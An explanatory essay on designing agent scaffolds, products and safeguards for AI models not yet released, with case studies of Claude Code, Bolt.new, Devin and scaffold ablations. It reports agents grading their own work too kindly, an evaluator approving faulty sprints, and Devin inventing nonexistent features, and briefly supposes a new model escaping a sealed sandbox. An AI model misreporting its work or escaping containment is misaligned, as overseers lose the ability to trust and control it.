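# Building products and safety tooling for AI models that do not yet exist

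## What does it mean to build for a model that does not yet exist?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A handful of companies train the strongest ones, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. Hardly anyone uses a model on its own. Engineers build products that use it, tests that measure what it can do, and safeguards that limit the harm it might cause. This work takes time, and the companies replace their models every few months. Engineers who start today will often finish after a new model has come out, so many of their design decisions are guesses about what that model will be able to do.

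### One request, step by step

By itself a model cannot open a file or run a program. It becomes an agent, meaning a model that pursues a task over many steps, when engineers wrap it in software that does those things on its behalf and feeds back the results. They call this software a scaffold or a harness. (Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) is a glossary that takes up the confusion over the two words.)

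*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. In its example, a user makes a small request: "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". The README is the file that introduces a software project.

The scaffold puts the user's sentence at the end of a long text and sends the whole text to the model. The text includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a product gives the model before any user request, and a list of tools the model may ask for, such as one that runs commands on the user's computer and one that searches the web. It also includes a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and another on which folder it is working in.

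The model's first reply contains some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the file's contents to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. The model may then output another request, such as one to run a command that edits the file, and the scaffold again runs the command and appends the result. The loop stops when the model replies with a message to the user and no further request. In Bolin's example, the message is that it has added a diagram of the client and the server. The main product of the work is the changed file on the user's computer.

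Fixing a bug works the same way. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that runs a failing test, reads the source files, edits the code and repeats until all the tests pass.

The text grows with every step, and a model can take only a limited amount into account at once, called its context window. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and exceed this limit, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. In an early version, the user had to type a command to have the model summarize the conversation. OpenAI later built this step into the service that runs its models, and Codex now does it automatically.

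Engineers tailor much of an agent's scaffold to particular models. Codex, for example, comes with instructions written for individual models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the scaffold and the model together. A new model in an old scaffold is therefore an untested combination.

The surrounding software also includes safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from a model, such as automatic filters, restricted access or human review. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a safeguard that redirects some questions to other models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when automatic checks flag a cybersecurity question, most Claude applications pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Developers try to decide in advance when they will need such measures.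 Their policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, and developers test each new model to see whether it has reached one.

### A year of releases

The launch dates of the Claude models give an idea of how far ahead a builder has to guess. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The April date for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the last date comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

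| Date | Model | Days since previous launch |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview (selected organisations only) | 49 |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 9 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | 12 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 24 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 |
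| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 9 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 33 |

That makes fourteen launch dates in 350 days, or one every 27 days on average. Not every launch brought a more capable model. Haiku 5.5 is a small, cheap model, and Opus 5.5 does most work about as well as Fable 5.1 did. But a builder who followed only the Opus line still got five replacements, about two months apart. A model can also become unavailable. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launching it and restored it on 1 July. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives.

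Building a tool can take longer than the gap between model releases. The team behind Bolt, an AI tool for making apps, needed three months to build a system for testing its agent, Anthropic reports. If the team had started the day Opus 4.5 came out, two newer Claude models would have been on sale by the time it finished. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published its main suite of tasks in March 2025 and the next version in January 2026. The new version increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR was also testing models during those ten months, so it didn't spend all of that time on the revision. Still, there were ten more Claude launches in the ten months after Opus 4.5 came out. Once the tests are built, running them on one new model typically takes at least another one to two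 weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Scaffolds themselves change much faster. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five open-source coding agents averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. So a team can patch its scaffold within days of a model launch, but finding out what to patch is the slow part. Anthropic says that teams without their own tests face weeks of checking when a stronger model appears, while teams with them can upgrade in days.

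Waiting for the next model before starting does not help much, because another will probably arrive before the work is done. Some teams deliberately design for future models. Anthropic's engineers, for instance, describe many of their features as passable with the current model and designed as "bets" on what models will be able to do in a few months.

The size of the next advance in AI capabilities is as hard to guess as its date. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In January 2026 the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, for Opus 4.5, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Three weeks later Opus 4.6 came out, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate is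 very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours), but in early March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecast was much too conservative.

Models also improve unevenly across tasks. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic reported that scores rose from 27.6% to 64.9% on a simulated robotics test and from 61.5% to 66.1% on one test of office work. A team planning for a better model would also have needed to predict which tasks it would improve on.

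### The Bitter Lesson

When discussing how much software to put around a model, some builders turn to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods which exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, "by a large margin". In chess, most researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same pattern followed in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, although far more becomes available in little more time than a typical project takes. Built-in knowledge therefore helps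 at first, then stops helping, and eventually hinders progress. Breakthroughs come from search and learning, the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

Sutton was writing about how to make AI, so applying the essay to scaffolds, the software around a finished model, is an analogy. A scaffold that splits every task into fixed steps contains its builder's knowledge of how to do the task, much as the old chess programs contained knowledge of chess. The next model corresponds to the next generation of computers. It arrives soon, and it may do better without the steps. Martin (2025), who builds agents, made the connection by warning that the "structure" people impose on models often limits how far the models can benefit from growing computation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which Martin co-wrote, argues that engineers design scaffolds around assumptions about what the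 model cannot do on its own, and that these assumptions go stale as models improve.

Developers still have reason to build some things in. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and a product has to work for its customers now. The analogy also fits only the parts of a scaffold that make up for a weakness in the model. Codex's note about which folders the agent may change is there because users want control over their own files, and they would still want that control with a more capable model.

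### Four ways to guess wrong

A new model may make a component useless. Suppose a travel company spends the spring writing a module that breaks each trip into steps, and the model released that summer plans trips just as well without it. The company has wasted the work, and it keeps paying to run and maintain the module until someone removes it.

A component can also limit the new model. Suppose a legal research tool cuts contracts into two-page pieces because the old model lost track of anything longer. The new model could handle the whole contract, but it still receives pieces that can separate a clause from the definition it depends on. This problem is harder to spot because the product works as well as it did before, and customers don't know it could work better.

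The expected ability may also fail to arrive. Suppose a start-up designs a video editor for a model that can follow a ten-minute clip, but the next release can still follow only two minutes. The builders will at least discover this kind of failure quickly.

Finally, the new model may be able to do something that the designers of a test or safeguard assumed it could not. For example, a company might let its agent run code unsupervised on a sealed-off machine because last year's model never found a way out, but the new model might find one.

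Wasted components, components that get in the way and missing abilities mainly raise costs and lower quality. A test or safeguard that the model has outgrown can leave people unprotected, and the failure may go unnoticed because ordinary users see nothing wrong and attackers have reason to keep quiet. Missing abilities can also create a safety risk, as when a company counts on a future model to do its safety monitoring and doesn't get the model it hoped for.

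Anthropic's engineers faced the problem of outgrown safeguards while designing Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents. In their first design, the code an agent wrote ran in the same place as the digital keys to customers' accounts. An obvious protection was to use keys that permit very little, but Anthropic thought this relied on an assumption about what the model could not do with a limited key, and noted that "Claude is getting increasingly smart". The engineers instead moved the keys to where the agent's code could not reach them.

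Anthropic built Mythos Preview before it had the safeguards to release it widely. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. When Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, the company said it did not plan a general release and would need better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before making such models widely available. It planned to try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use.

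## Does betting on the next model pay off?

Betting on the next model has been very successful for a few products. The best known is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At first it wrote about a tenth of the code of its creator, Boris Cherny, and now it writes all of it. Cherny advises founders to build for the model they expect to have in six months. But other well-known products made the same bet and launched long before any model could do what they needed.

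### Claude Code

Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024. In February 2026 he described what followed in two interviews, Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* and Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*. The website Versolexis has machine-generated transcripts of both.

The first version was a chat program that ran in a terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands. Cherny wrote it to learn how to use Anthropic's models from his own software, and he chose the terminal so he wouldn't have to design an interface. He then added a tool, copied from an example in Anthropic's documentation, that let the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run commands on his computer. When he asked what music he was listening to, the model wrote a short script that looked up the song in his music player, which he hadn't thought it could do. His post announcing the program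 inside the company got two likes.

Even so, a fifth of Anthropic's engineers used the first internal release of Claude Code on its first day, according to Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. The model was still bad at programming, so early users mainly gave it tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as running routine commands and writing unit tests, which are small checks on individual pieces of code.

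Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025. Cherny told Y Combinator that it was then writing maybe 10% of his code. In the other interview, also on Versolexis, he put the figure at 20% in February and 30% in May, when he still did most of his coding in Cursor, a rival product. The share reached 100% in November, the month Anthropic launched Opus 4.5. These figures are his recollections, and the two for February disagree, but by either one Claude Code wrote only a small share of his code when it was released.

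Cherny also says that Claude Code was not a hit at first and that people took many months to understand what it was for. He dates the first turning point to May 2025 and Claude Opus 4, the first model he trusted to write much code. Growth sped up then, and again in November. He says that the agent would run alone for about 30 seconds before going wrong when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for 20 to 30 minutes when it used Opus 4.6.

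McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that Claude Code succeeded because it was the first product to give a model autonomy at the right time, which he places at the launch in February 2025. Cherny's account suggests that February was early. The model that made the product catch on came three months later, and the one that took over his programming came nine months after the launch. Counting from the first prototype, the bet behind the six-month rule took about a year to succeed fully.

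Meanwhile, the team kept rewriting the program. By February 2026, Cherny said, no part of it was more than six months old, and the team was adding and removing tools every couple of weeks. He reasons that work on the scaffold might improve results by 10% to 20%, but the next model then wipes out the gain. A builder can do that work and redo it later, or wait for the next model to bring the improvement without that work. The team keeps a framed copy of Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* on the wall, and by August 2026 it had deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, McAteer reports.

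Some of the parts can be thrown away with little loss. In "plan mode", for example, the agent proposes a plan and writes no code until the user approves it. Cherny wrote the feature in about half an hour on a Sunday night, and it only adds a sentence asking the model not to code yet. He told Y Combinator that plan mode might be unnecessary within a month, although he was starting about 80% of his sessions in it at the time.

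He has also guessed wrong. In early 2025 he expected something to replace the terminal within three months, but people were still using it a year later. Once the model rarely opened the wrong file, the team changed Claude Code to show a one-line summary instead of listing every file it read. The team was right about the model but misjudged its users, who complained that they wanted the details. It then added a setting that brings them back.

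### Bolt.new

Anthropic makes its own models, so Claude Code is weak evidence of whether the advice works for anyone else. Bolt.new, a tool that builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language, is a better test because its maker, StackBlitz, buys its models from other companies. According to a popular account, StackBlitz had the idea early, shelved it, and revived it when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out.

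In Latent Space's late 2024 podcast episode *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents, and >$8m ARR in 2 months*, StackBlitz's chief executive, Eric Simons, says the company tried to build Bolt.new in January and February 2024 with the best models available. The models could not write code accurately or quickly enough without a lot of extra software to look up relevant material, and that software caused problems of its own, so StackBlitz put the project aside. Growth Unhinged's *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months* dates the prototype to February 2024 and Simons's first access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet to June. By 1 July he had the company working on the prototype again. In Evil Martians' *bolt.new from StackBlitz*, Simons calls the model "the enabling technology that made this product possible, period". This account comes mostly from Simons, but its details are consistent across these sources.

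The popular version of the story leaves out that StackBlitz came close to shutting down. The company had spent seven years on software that runs a complete programming environment inside a browser tab, and had hardly any revenue. AI Engineer's *Why Bolt.new's AI pivot started with its browser runtime* (2025) describes a board meeting in December 2023 at which the company faced a shutdown. The board gave Simons until the end of 2024 to show real progress. If a good enough model had arrived a year later, StackBlitz might not have survived to use it. Growth Unhinged warns against taking the story as a reason to just keep building and wait for growth.

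The seven years did matter, because setting up a computer for programming is one of the hardest parts for a beginner, and StackBlitz had already removed that step. Many of Bolt.new's customers had never written software.

Simons's bet was also smaller than Cherny's. He built a prototype, saw it fail, and went back to it when a better model appeared, rather than releasing a product that barely worked and counting on the next model to fix it. His approach took StackBlitz a few weeks of work and didn't require a forecast.

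Being early with the right model did not protect Bolt for long, since competitors could buy the same model. Asplund reports in *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding* that people making personal projects left quickly because switching to another tool was very easy. Bolt has since turned to product and engineering teams at businesses.

### Three bets that came early

In spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a free program called AutoGPT became very popular with programmers. The user gave it a goal, and the program ran the model in essentially the same loop that Codex and Claude Code use today. AutoGPT's builders assumed that a model could manage a long series of steps without help, but the models of 2023 made too many mistakes. McAteer argues that a loop amplifies whatever ability a model has, and that below a certain level of ability it mostly amplifies errors.

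In late 2024, a host of the Latent Space podcast called AutoGPT the biggest thing of 2023 but said it was no longer really relevant. He attributed its decline to people not knowing what to do with a general-purpose agent. His guest Itamar Friedman, who runs the coding company Qodo, agreed and expected specialised agents to keep winning. Claude Code came out less than three months later, and people were soon using it to analyse data, recover wedding photos from a damaged disk and monitor tomato plants. These uses suggest that the demand existed and that AutoGPT mainly lacked a good enough model. AutoGPT's developers have since turned it into a platform where users assemble agents from ready-made blocks, which leaves fewer decisions to the model.

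The start-up Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. It was supposed to take a programming task and finish it alone, including finding and fixing its own mistakes. Answer.AI, a small research lab, tried it on 20 tasks and published the results in January 2025. Devin succeeded at three, failed at 14 and gave unclear results on the remaining three. (McAteer gives the same success rate, about 15%.)

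Devin's successes included copying data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. In one failed task, the testers asked it to set up several applications on a hosting service in a way the service did not allow. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features the service did not have. The testers found no way to predict which tasks Devin could complete, so they could not give it only those. Cognition stayed in business and kept improving Devin. In late 2025, Cognition reported that customers were accepting 67% of the code changes Devin proposed, up from 34% a year before.

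Apple's bet was the most public of the three. In June 2024 it announced a personalised version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would draw on a user's messages, emails and calendar, understand what was on the screen and take actions inside apps. In the demonstration, a user asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight in an email and checked its arrival time. Apple advertised these features with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025 it said the features would take longer than expected.

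In June 2025, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company had a working version of the personalised Siri it had demonstrated a year earlier, but it wasn't reliable enough to release. Apple had assumed that more engineering would make it reliable, but ended up rebuilding the system on a different design. In January 2026, 19 months after the demonstration, Apple announced that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini and promised the personalised Siri for later that year.

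### Why a good demonstration is not enough

AutoGPT, Devin and the new Siri all looked impressive in demonstrations. One of Latent Space's hosts remarked to Simons that many people had shown off coding agents on Twitter that didn't really work. A demonstration shows that a system can do something once, but customers need it to work nearly every time, which gets harder as tasks get longer.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. The chance of finishing the task correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the agent fails about one task in three. McAteer does the same calculation for 95% per step and gets about 36%. The table shows the chance of success for several levels of per-step reliability.

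| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 1% |
| 98% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Developers can make a convincing video of an agent that succeeds only 36% of the time. If they record five attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. If the agent with 98% reliability catches and repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 99%, and its success rate on 20 steps rises from 67% to 82%. This is one reason builders let coding agents run tests on their own work. An assistant that sends an email to the wrong person can't undo the mistake.

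The table also helps explain why these bets are so hard to time. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% is enough to take a 20-step task from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time. A product can therefore be nearly useless with one model and popular with the next, as Bolt.new was. The same arithmetic makes it hard to finish a product that almost works. Apple may have thought it was a few months from release, but each further gain in whole-task success required removing a large share of the remaining mistakes.

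Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can hide this problem because most score a model on a single attempt at each question or on the best of several attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure consistency. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues gave them to 18 models from leading developers.

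The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when they got credit for a family of related questions if at least one of four attempts succeeded. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and related questions. Repetition alone explains most of that drop, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all four independent attempts only 89% of the time. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from about 8 percentage points to 80.

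The results don't apply equally to every product. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. An agent that works only with code would probably avoid many of these failures. But the questions are elementary and the models were among the best available in November 2026, so a builder can't assume that a model that wins mathematics competitions will always read a sign correctly. METR's time horizon needs similar care, because it is the length of task at which a model is expected to fail half the time.

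### Does the six-month advice work for everyone?

Cherny and Simons get asked for advice because their products succeeded, while start-ups that ran out of money waiting for a better model don't get interviewed. Founders therefore can't use these success stories to judge how often such bets pay off. Cherny says that about half of his ideas are bad and that most of his first prototypes at Anthropic never shipped. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, cautions against generalising from one of Cherny's favourite examples, in which the developer Jared Sumner used Claude to rewrite a large program called Bun in days. Other teams should not expect the same result, because Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone.

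Cherny also had information that most founders lack. Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* (2026) describes the team he joined as working between product and model development. He worked on model training for a month before he built Claude Code. His team can still test ideas on people who know the models unusually well. Willison, who discussed Claude Code with Anthropic staff in 2026, notes that the company gives new features to employees first and ships only those they keep using.

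More importantly, Cherny knew that Anthropic had long planned to make its models good at coding first, then at using tools, then at operating computers. His bet that Claude would become a better programmer was a bet on his employer's main project. Simons got an early look at a new model from a supplier, but a founder who needs models to understand video better may not know whether any lab is working on it. Even inside knowledge isn't enough, though. Apple was developing its own models and still misjudged when Siri would be ready.

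Coding may also be an unusually favourable case. Cherny told Platformer that when he calls coding "solved" he means the kind he does, in fairly new and simple programs. He said the model still makes mistakes for customers whose programs are very large and complicated. Building a product for those customers would have meant betting on a model further in the future, even though the ability it needed is also called coding.

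The consequences of being wrong also varied. Claude Code began with one engineer at a company that could wait, and it was useful for small chores from the start. StackBlitz had only a shelved prototype at stake. Apple had told the public what Siri would do and used those promises to sell phones, so when the technology came late, it had to delay features its customers had been promised.

Most businesses also need something that works now. Rahul Sengottuvelu is the chief technology officer of Ramp, which makes software for managing company spending. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, a series of conversations between Cherny and Anthropic's customers, he says that Ramp tries to build for models three to six months away and keeps removing scaffold that newer models make unnecessary. He adds that the product still has to work today, "because otherwise we won't have a business".

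Spotify's experience suggests that temporary scaffolding can be worth much more than the 10% to 20% Cherny mentions. Niklas Gustavsson, the company's chief architect, tells Cherny in Anthropic's *Office Hours* that Spotify began using language models to automate code changes before Claude existed. At first, the company gave the model some code and asked for the finished change, which worked badly. Later it added a judge, a separate use of a model to check whether each change did what Spotify intended. Gustavsson recalls the success rate rising from 20–30% to about 80%. Spotify removed the judge after newer models made it unnecessary, but until then the judge made the tool usable with models that were not good enough on their own.

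## Which parts of an agent's scaffold does a better model make useless?

Spotify dropped its judge once newer models no longer needed it. Three others have published detailed accounts of what they removed from a scaffold and why: an Anthropic engineer whose agents build whole applications, the team behind Claude Code, and the university researchers who made SWE-agent, an early coding agent. Most of the parts they removed had compensated for something an older model did badly. Components that determine what to build, or check work at the limit of the model's ability, have lasted longer.

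### Anthropic's application builder

Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes a scaffold that turns a request of one to four sentences into a complete application without human help. Rajasekaran, who works on Anthropic's Labs team, started from an earlier scaffold that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The earlier scaffold had to handle jobs too long for one context window. Compaction, which means summarizing the conversation as Codex does, was not enough for Sonnet 4.5. The model lost track of long jobs as its context window filled, and it wrapped up work early when it neared its own estimate of the limit. Anthropic calls this habit "context anxiety", and it persisted after compaction.

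The engineers therefore used context resets. Between sessions, the scaffold cleared the context window and started a new agent with a handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets solved the problem, but they made each run slower and more expensive, and the new agent depended on the handoff being complete. Opus 4.5 mostly no longer finished early, so Rajasekaran removed the resets and let the agents work in one continuous session, using compaction to keep the context short enough.

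Opus 4.5 still had other weaknesses, and Rajasekaran's new scaffold used three agents to deal with them. The first, a planner, expanded the user's request into a full product specification. Without it, the coding agent would start straight away and build an application with fewer features. Rajasekaran told the planner to leave the technical details open, because a mistake in the specification would carry over into everything built on it.

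The second agent, the generator, wrote the code. It worked in sprints, taking one feature at a time from the specification, because the model lost coherence when it tried to build a large application all at once.

The third agent was an evaluator. Agents that grade their own work tend to praise it even when a person can see that it is mediocre, and Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of itself. The evaluator clicked through the application in a browser as a user would, then graded the sprint on functionality, visual design, code quality and how fully the product had been developed. If any grade fell below a threshold, the sprint failed and the generator got a detailed list of faults. Before each sprint, the two agents agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One agreement had 27 criteria for a single part of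 a game editor.

In early runs, the evaluator would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor, and approve the sprint anyway. Rajasekaran went through several rounds of reading its logs for bad judgments and rewriting its instructions before its grading was reasonable.

Rajasekaran compared a single agent with the full scaffold by asking each for a program for making retro video games, both using Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the scaffold took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked right at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The scaffold planned 16 features, including sound and animation, over ten sprints. Its games worked, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

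A $200 bill was a good reason to look for parts of the scaffold to remove. Rajasekaran first cut the scaffold back radically while also trying some new ideas. The results got worse, and it became hard to tell which parts had been helping. Rajasekaran then removed one component at a time and looked at what changed, an experiment called an ablation.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and the sprints were the first part of the scaffold to be removed. With the new model, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The evaluator then checked the work at the end of the run instead of after every sprint.

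Rajasekaran kept the planner because the generator still built too little when given only the short request. A one-sentence request leaves most decisions about a product open, and better programming skill does not settle them.

The evaluator's value now depended on the task. Opus 4.6 could reliably do many tasks that had been at the edge of Opus 4.5's ability, and on those the evaluator only added cost. It still helped with harder tasks. In a test of the simplified scaffold, Rajasekaran asked for a browser-based music production program, and the run took about four hours and $124. The evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. In its second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. It was less useful for judging the music because Claude cannot hear.

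While simplifying the scaffold, Rajasekaran also added instructions for building an AI agent into each application. Claude's training data covered this recent technique only thinly, so the scaffold could supply knowledge the model lacked.

These are one engineer's judgments from a few runs. The drop from $200 to $124 doesn't measure what the simplification saved, because the two runs built different programs with different models. The sprints were removed at about the time the new model arrived, so it is hard to know whether Opus 4.5 could have managed with less structure. The context resets are a clearer case, because Anthropic had identified the specific habit the resets corrected and could see that the newer model mostly lacked it.

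### Claude Code's system prompt

The Claude Code team cut its system prompt by 80% for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, removing many rules, examples and instructions for using tools. Anthropic's coding evaluations showed no measurable loss, according to the company's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team.

One old rule for code comments was to "default to writing no comments" and never to write more than one short line. This was sometimes bad advice, because complicated code may need a longer explanation and some users want one. But older models often wrote incorrect comments, so the team accepted the trade-off. The new rule is "Write code that reads like the surrounding code", including its naming, style and number of comments. Claude now has to look at the project and decide what fits, which older models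 did not do well enough.

A standing instruction that is right nine times out of ten will still be wrong very often. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, gives an example from Cat Wu. The prompt used to tell Claude to verify every change to an application's user interface. Running the whole application is a waste of time when someone only wants a word changed quickly. The team then limited the instruction to larger changes, but Wu was not happy with that version either, because Claude has to guess what counts as large and some small changes need testing too.

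Rules can also contradict each other. When Anthropic read transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, it found requests that contained both an instruction to add appropriate documentation and a ban on comments. These conflicts arose because the system prompt, the user's request and other stored instructions all reached the model together. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason about the conflict first.

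Early Opus 4 models needed many examples, but newer models stayed too close to the ones they saw, and Shihipar told Willison that Claude was more creative without them. The team now tries to make the tools easier to understand instead. For instance, the to-do list tool gives Claude three possible statuses for a task (pending, in progress and completed), and these options suggest how to use it. Rajasekaran similarly found in a web design experiment that telling the agents "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike.

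The 80% figure overstates how much guidance the new models can do without, because some of it has only moved. Instructions for reviewing code and verifying work are now in separate files, called skills, which Claude opens when it needs them. Claude also looks up the full descriptions of some tools only when it is about to use them. Other passages were removed entirely, such as repeats of tool instructions that earlier models sometimes needed to see twice.

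Older models still get the full prompt. Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model, and Wu says that only the most advanced ones get the short version. This means more prompts to maintain. Saving money by sending easy tasks to a cheaper model also becomes harder because, as Willison points out, a prompt that relies on the model's judgment fails with a model that has less judgment.

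The finding of no measurable loss depends on what Anthropic measures. Wu says the team is not fully confident in its evaluations of prompt changes. These mainly check whether Claude can fix a bug and pass all the tests when it has all the code and a complete description of the task. A program with useless comments can pass those tests as easily as one with good comments, so the evaluations could easily miss any harm from dropping the old rule. The team is adding evaluations for behaviour that annoys users, such as finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue, but these don't yet cover everything.

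OpenAI has reported a similar result, and in its case the shorter prompts were better. In a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%, according to its advice on prompting GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes. The companies reached the same advice separately, though each tested its own models on its own tasks.

### From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent

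The Claude Code team has also removed its special search tools, and Claude now searches files with ordinary shell commands. The team kept a special tool for editing files, mainly because it lets Claude Code show users each change and ask for approval. Wu thinks the team could probably remove the editing tool too for people who no longer approve every edit.

In 2024, search and editing tools like these were a research advance. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models need software interfaces designed for them, much as human programmers need a good code editor. The paper tested this idea on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its changes pass a set of tests it has not seen.

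Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, had trouble working through a plain shell. The shell had no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and the model got no warning when an edit broke the code. A search could also fill the context window with irrelevant results. SWE-agent dealt with each of these weaknesses:

- A file viewer showed up to 100 lines at a time, and an editing command replaced a chosen range of lines and displayed the result.
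- An automatic check rejected edits that introduced serious errors, such as a missing bracket, and asked the model to try again.
- Search commands returned short summaries. If there were more than 50 matches, the agent had to write a narrower query.
- The scaffold kept the last five results from the computer in full and shortened each earlier one to a single line.

Yang and colleagues then removed or changed these parts one at a time on a set of 300 problems, called SWE-bench Lite.

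| Version of the scaffold, with GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Without the search commands | 15.7% |
| Without the check on edits | 15.0% |
| With all earlier results kept in full | 15.0% |
| With the viewer showing whole files | 12.7% |
| With search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| Plain shell only | 11.0% |
| Without the editing command | 10.3% |

One percentage point is only three problems, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. But the editing command clearly mattered, and the runs showed why the check on edits helped. In more than half of the runs on the full benchmark, the model made at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

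A badly designed tool could be worse than none. The agent solved fewer problems with a search tool modeled on the kind human programmers use, which shows one result at a time, than with no search tool. It tended to go through every match, which used up its budget or its context window.

In July 2025, the same group released mini-SWE-agent. The agent is about 100 lines of Python, plus some more to connect it to a model and a computer. Its only tool is the shell, with no special viewer or editor. It keeps the whole history of the task instead of shortening old results. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had selected from the original benchmark. More elaborate scaffolds got about 70% with that model. The SWE-agent team later reported 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

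The SWE-agent team now says of its earlier tools that "a lot of this is not needed at all". It recommends mini-SWE-agent as the default and keeps the original for people who want to experiment with tools or with ways of shortening the history. According to SWE-agent's project page, mini-SWE-agent already performs as well as the original and will eventually replace it.

The model and the set of problems both changed between the 18% and 65% results, so the rise does not measure the effect of simplifying the scaffold. With the same model, mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of the problems and a more elaborate scaffold solved about 70%. This suggests that an elaborate scaffold still helped in 2025, perhaps by 25 problems out of 500, but much less than the tools had helped GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, when SWE-agent solved 64% more problems than the plain shell did. Since mini-SWE-agent dropped all the special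 tools together, the comparison can't show which of them might still have helped a little.

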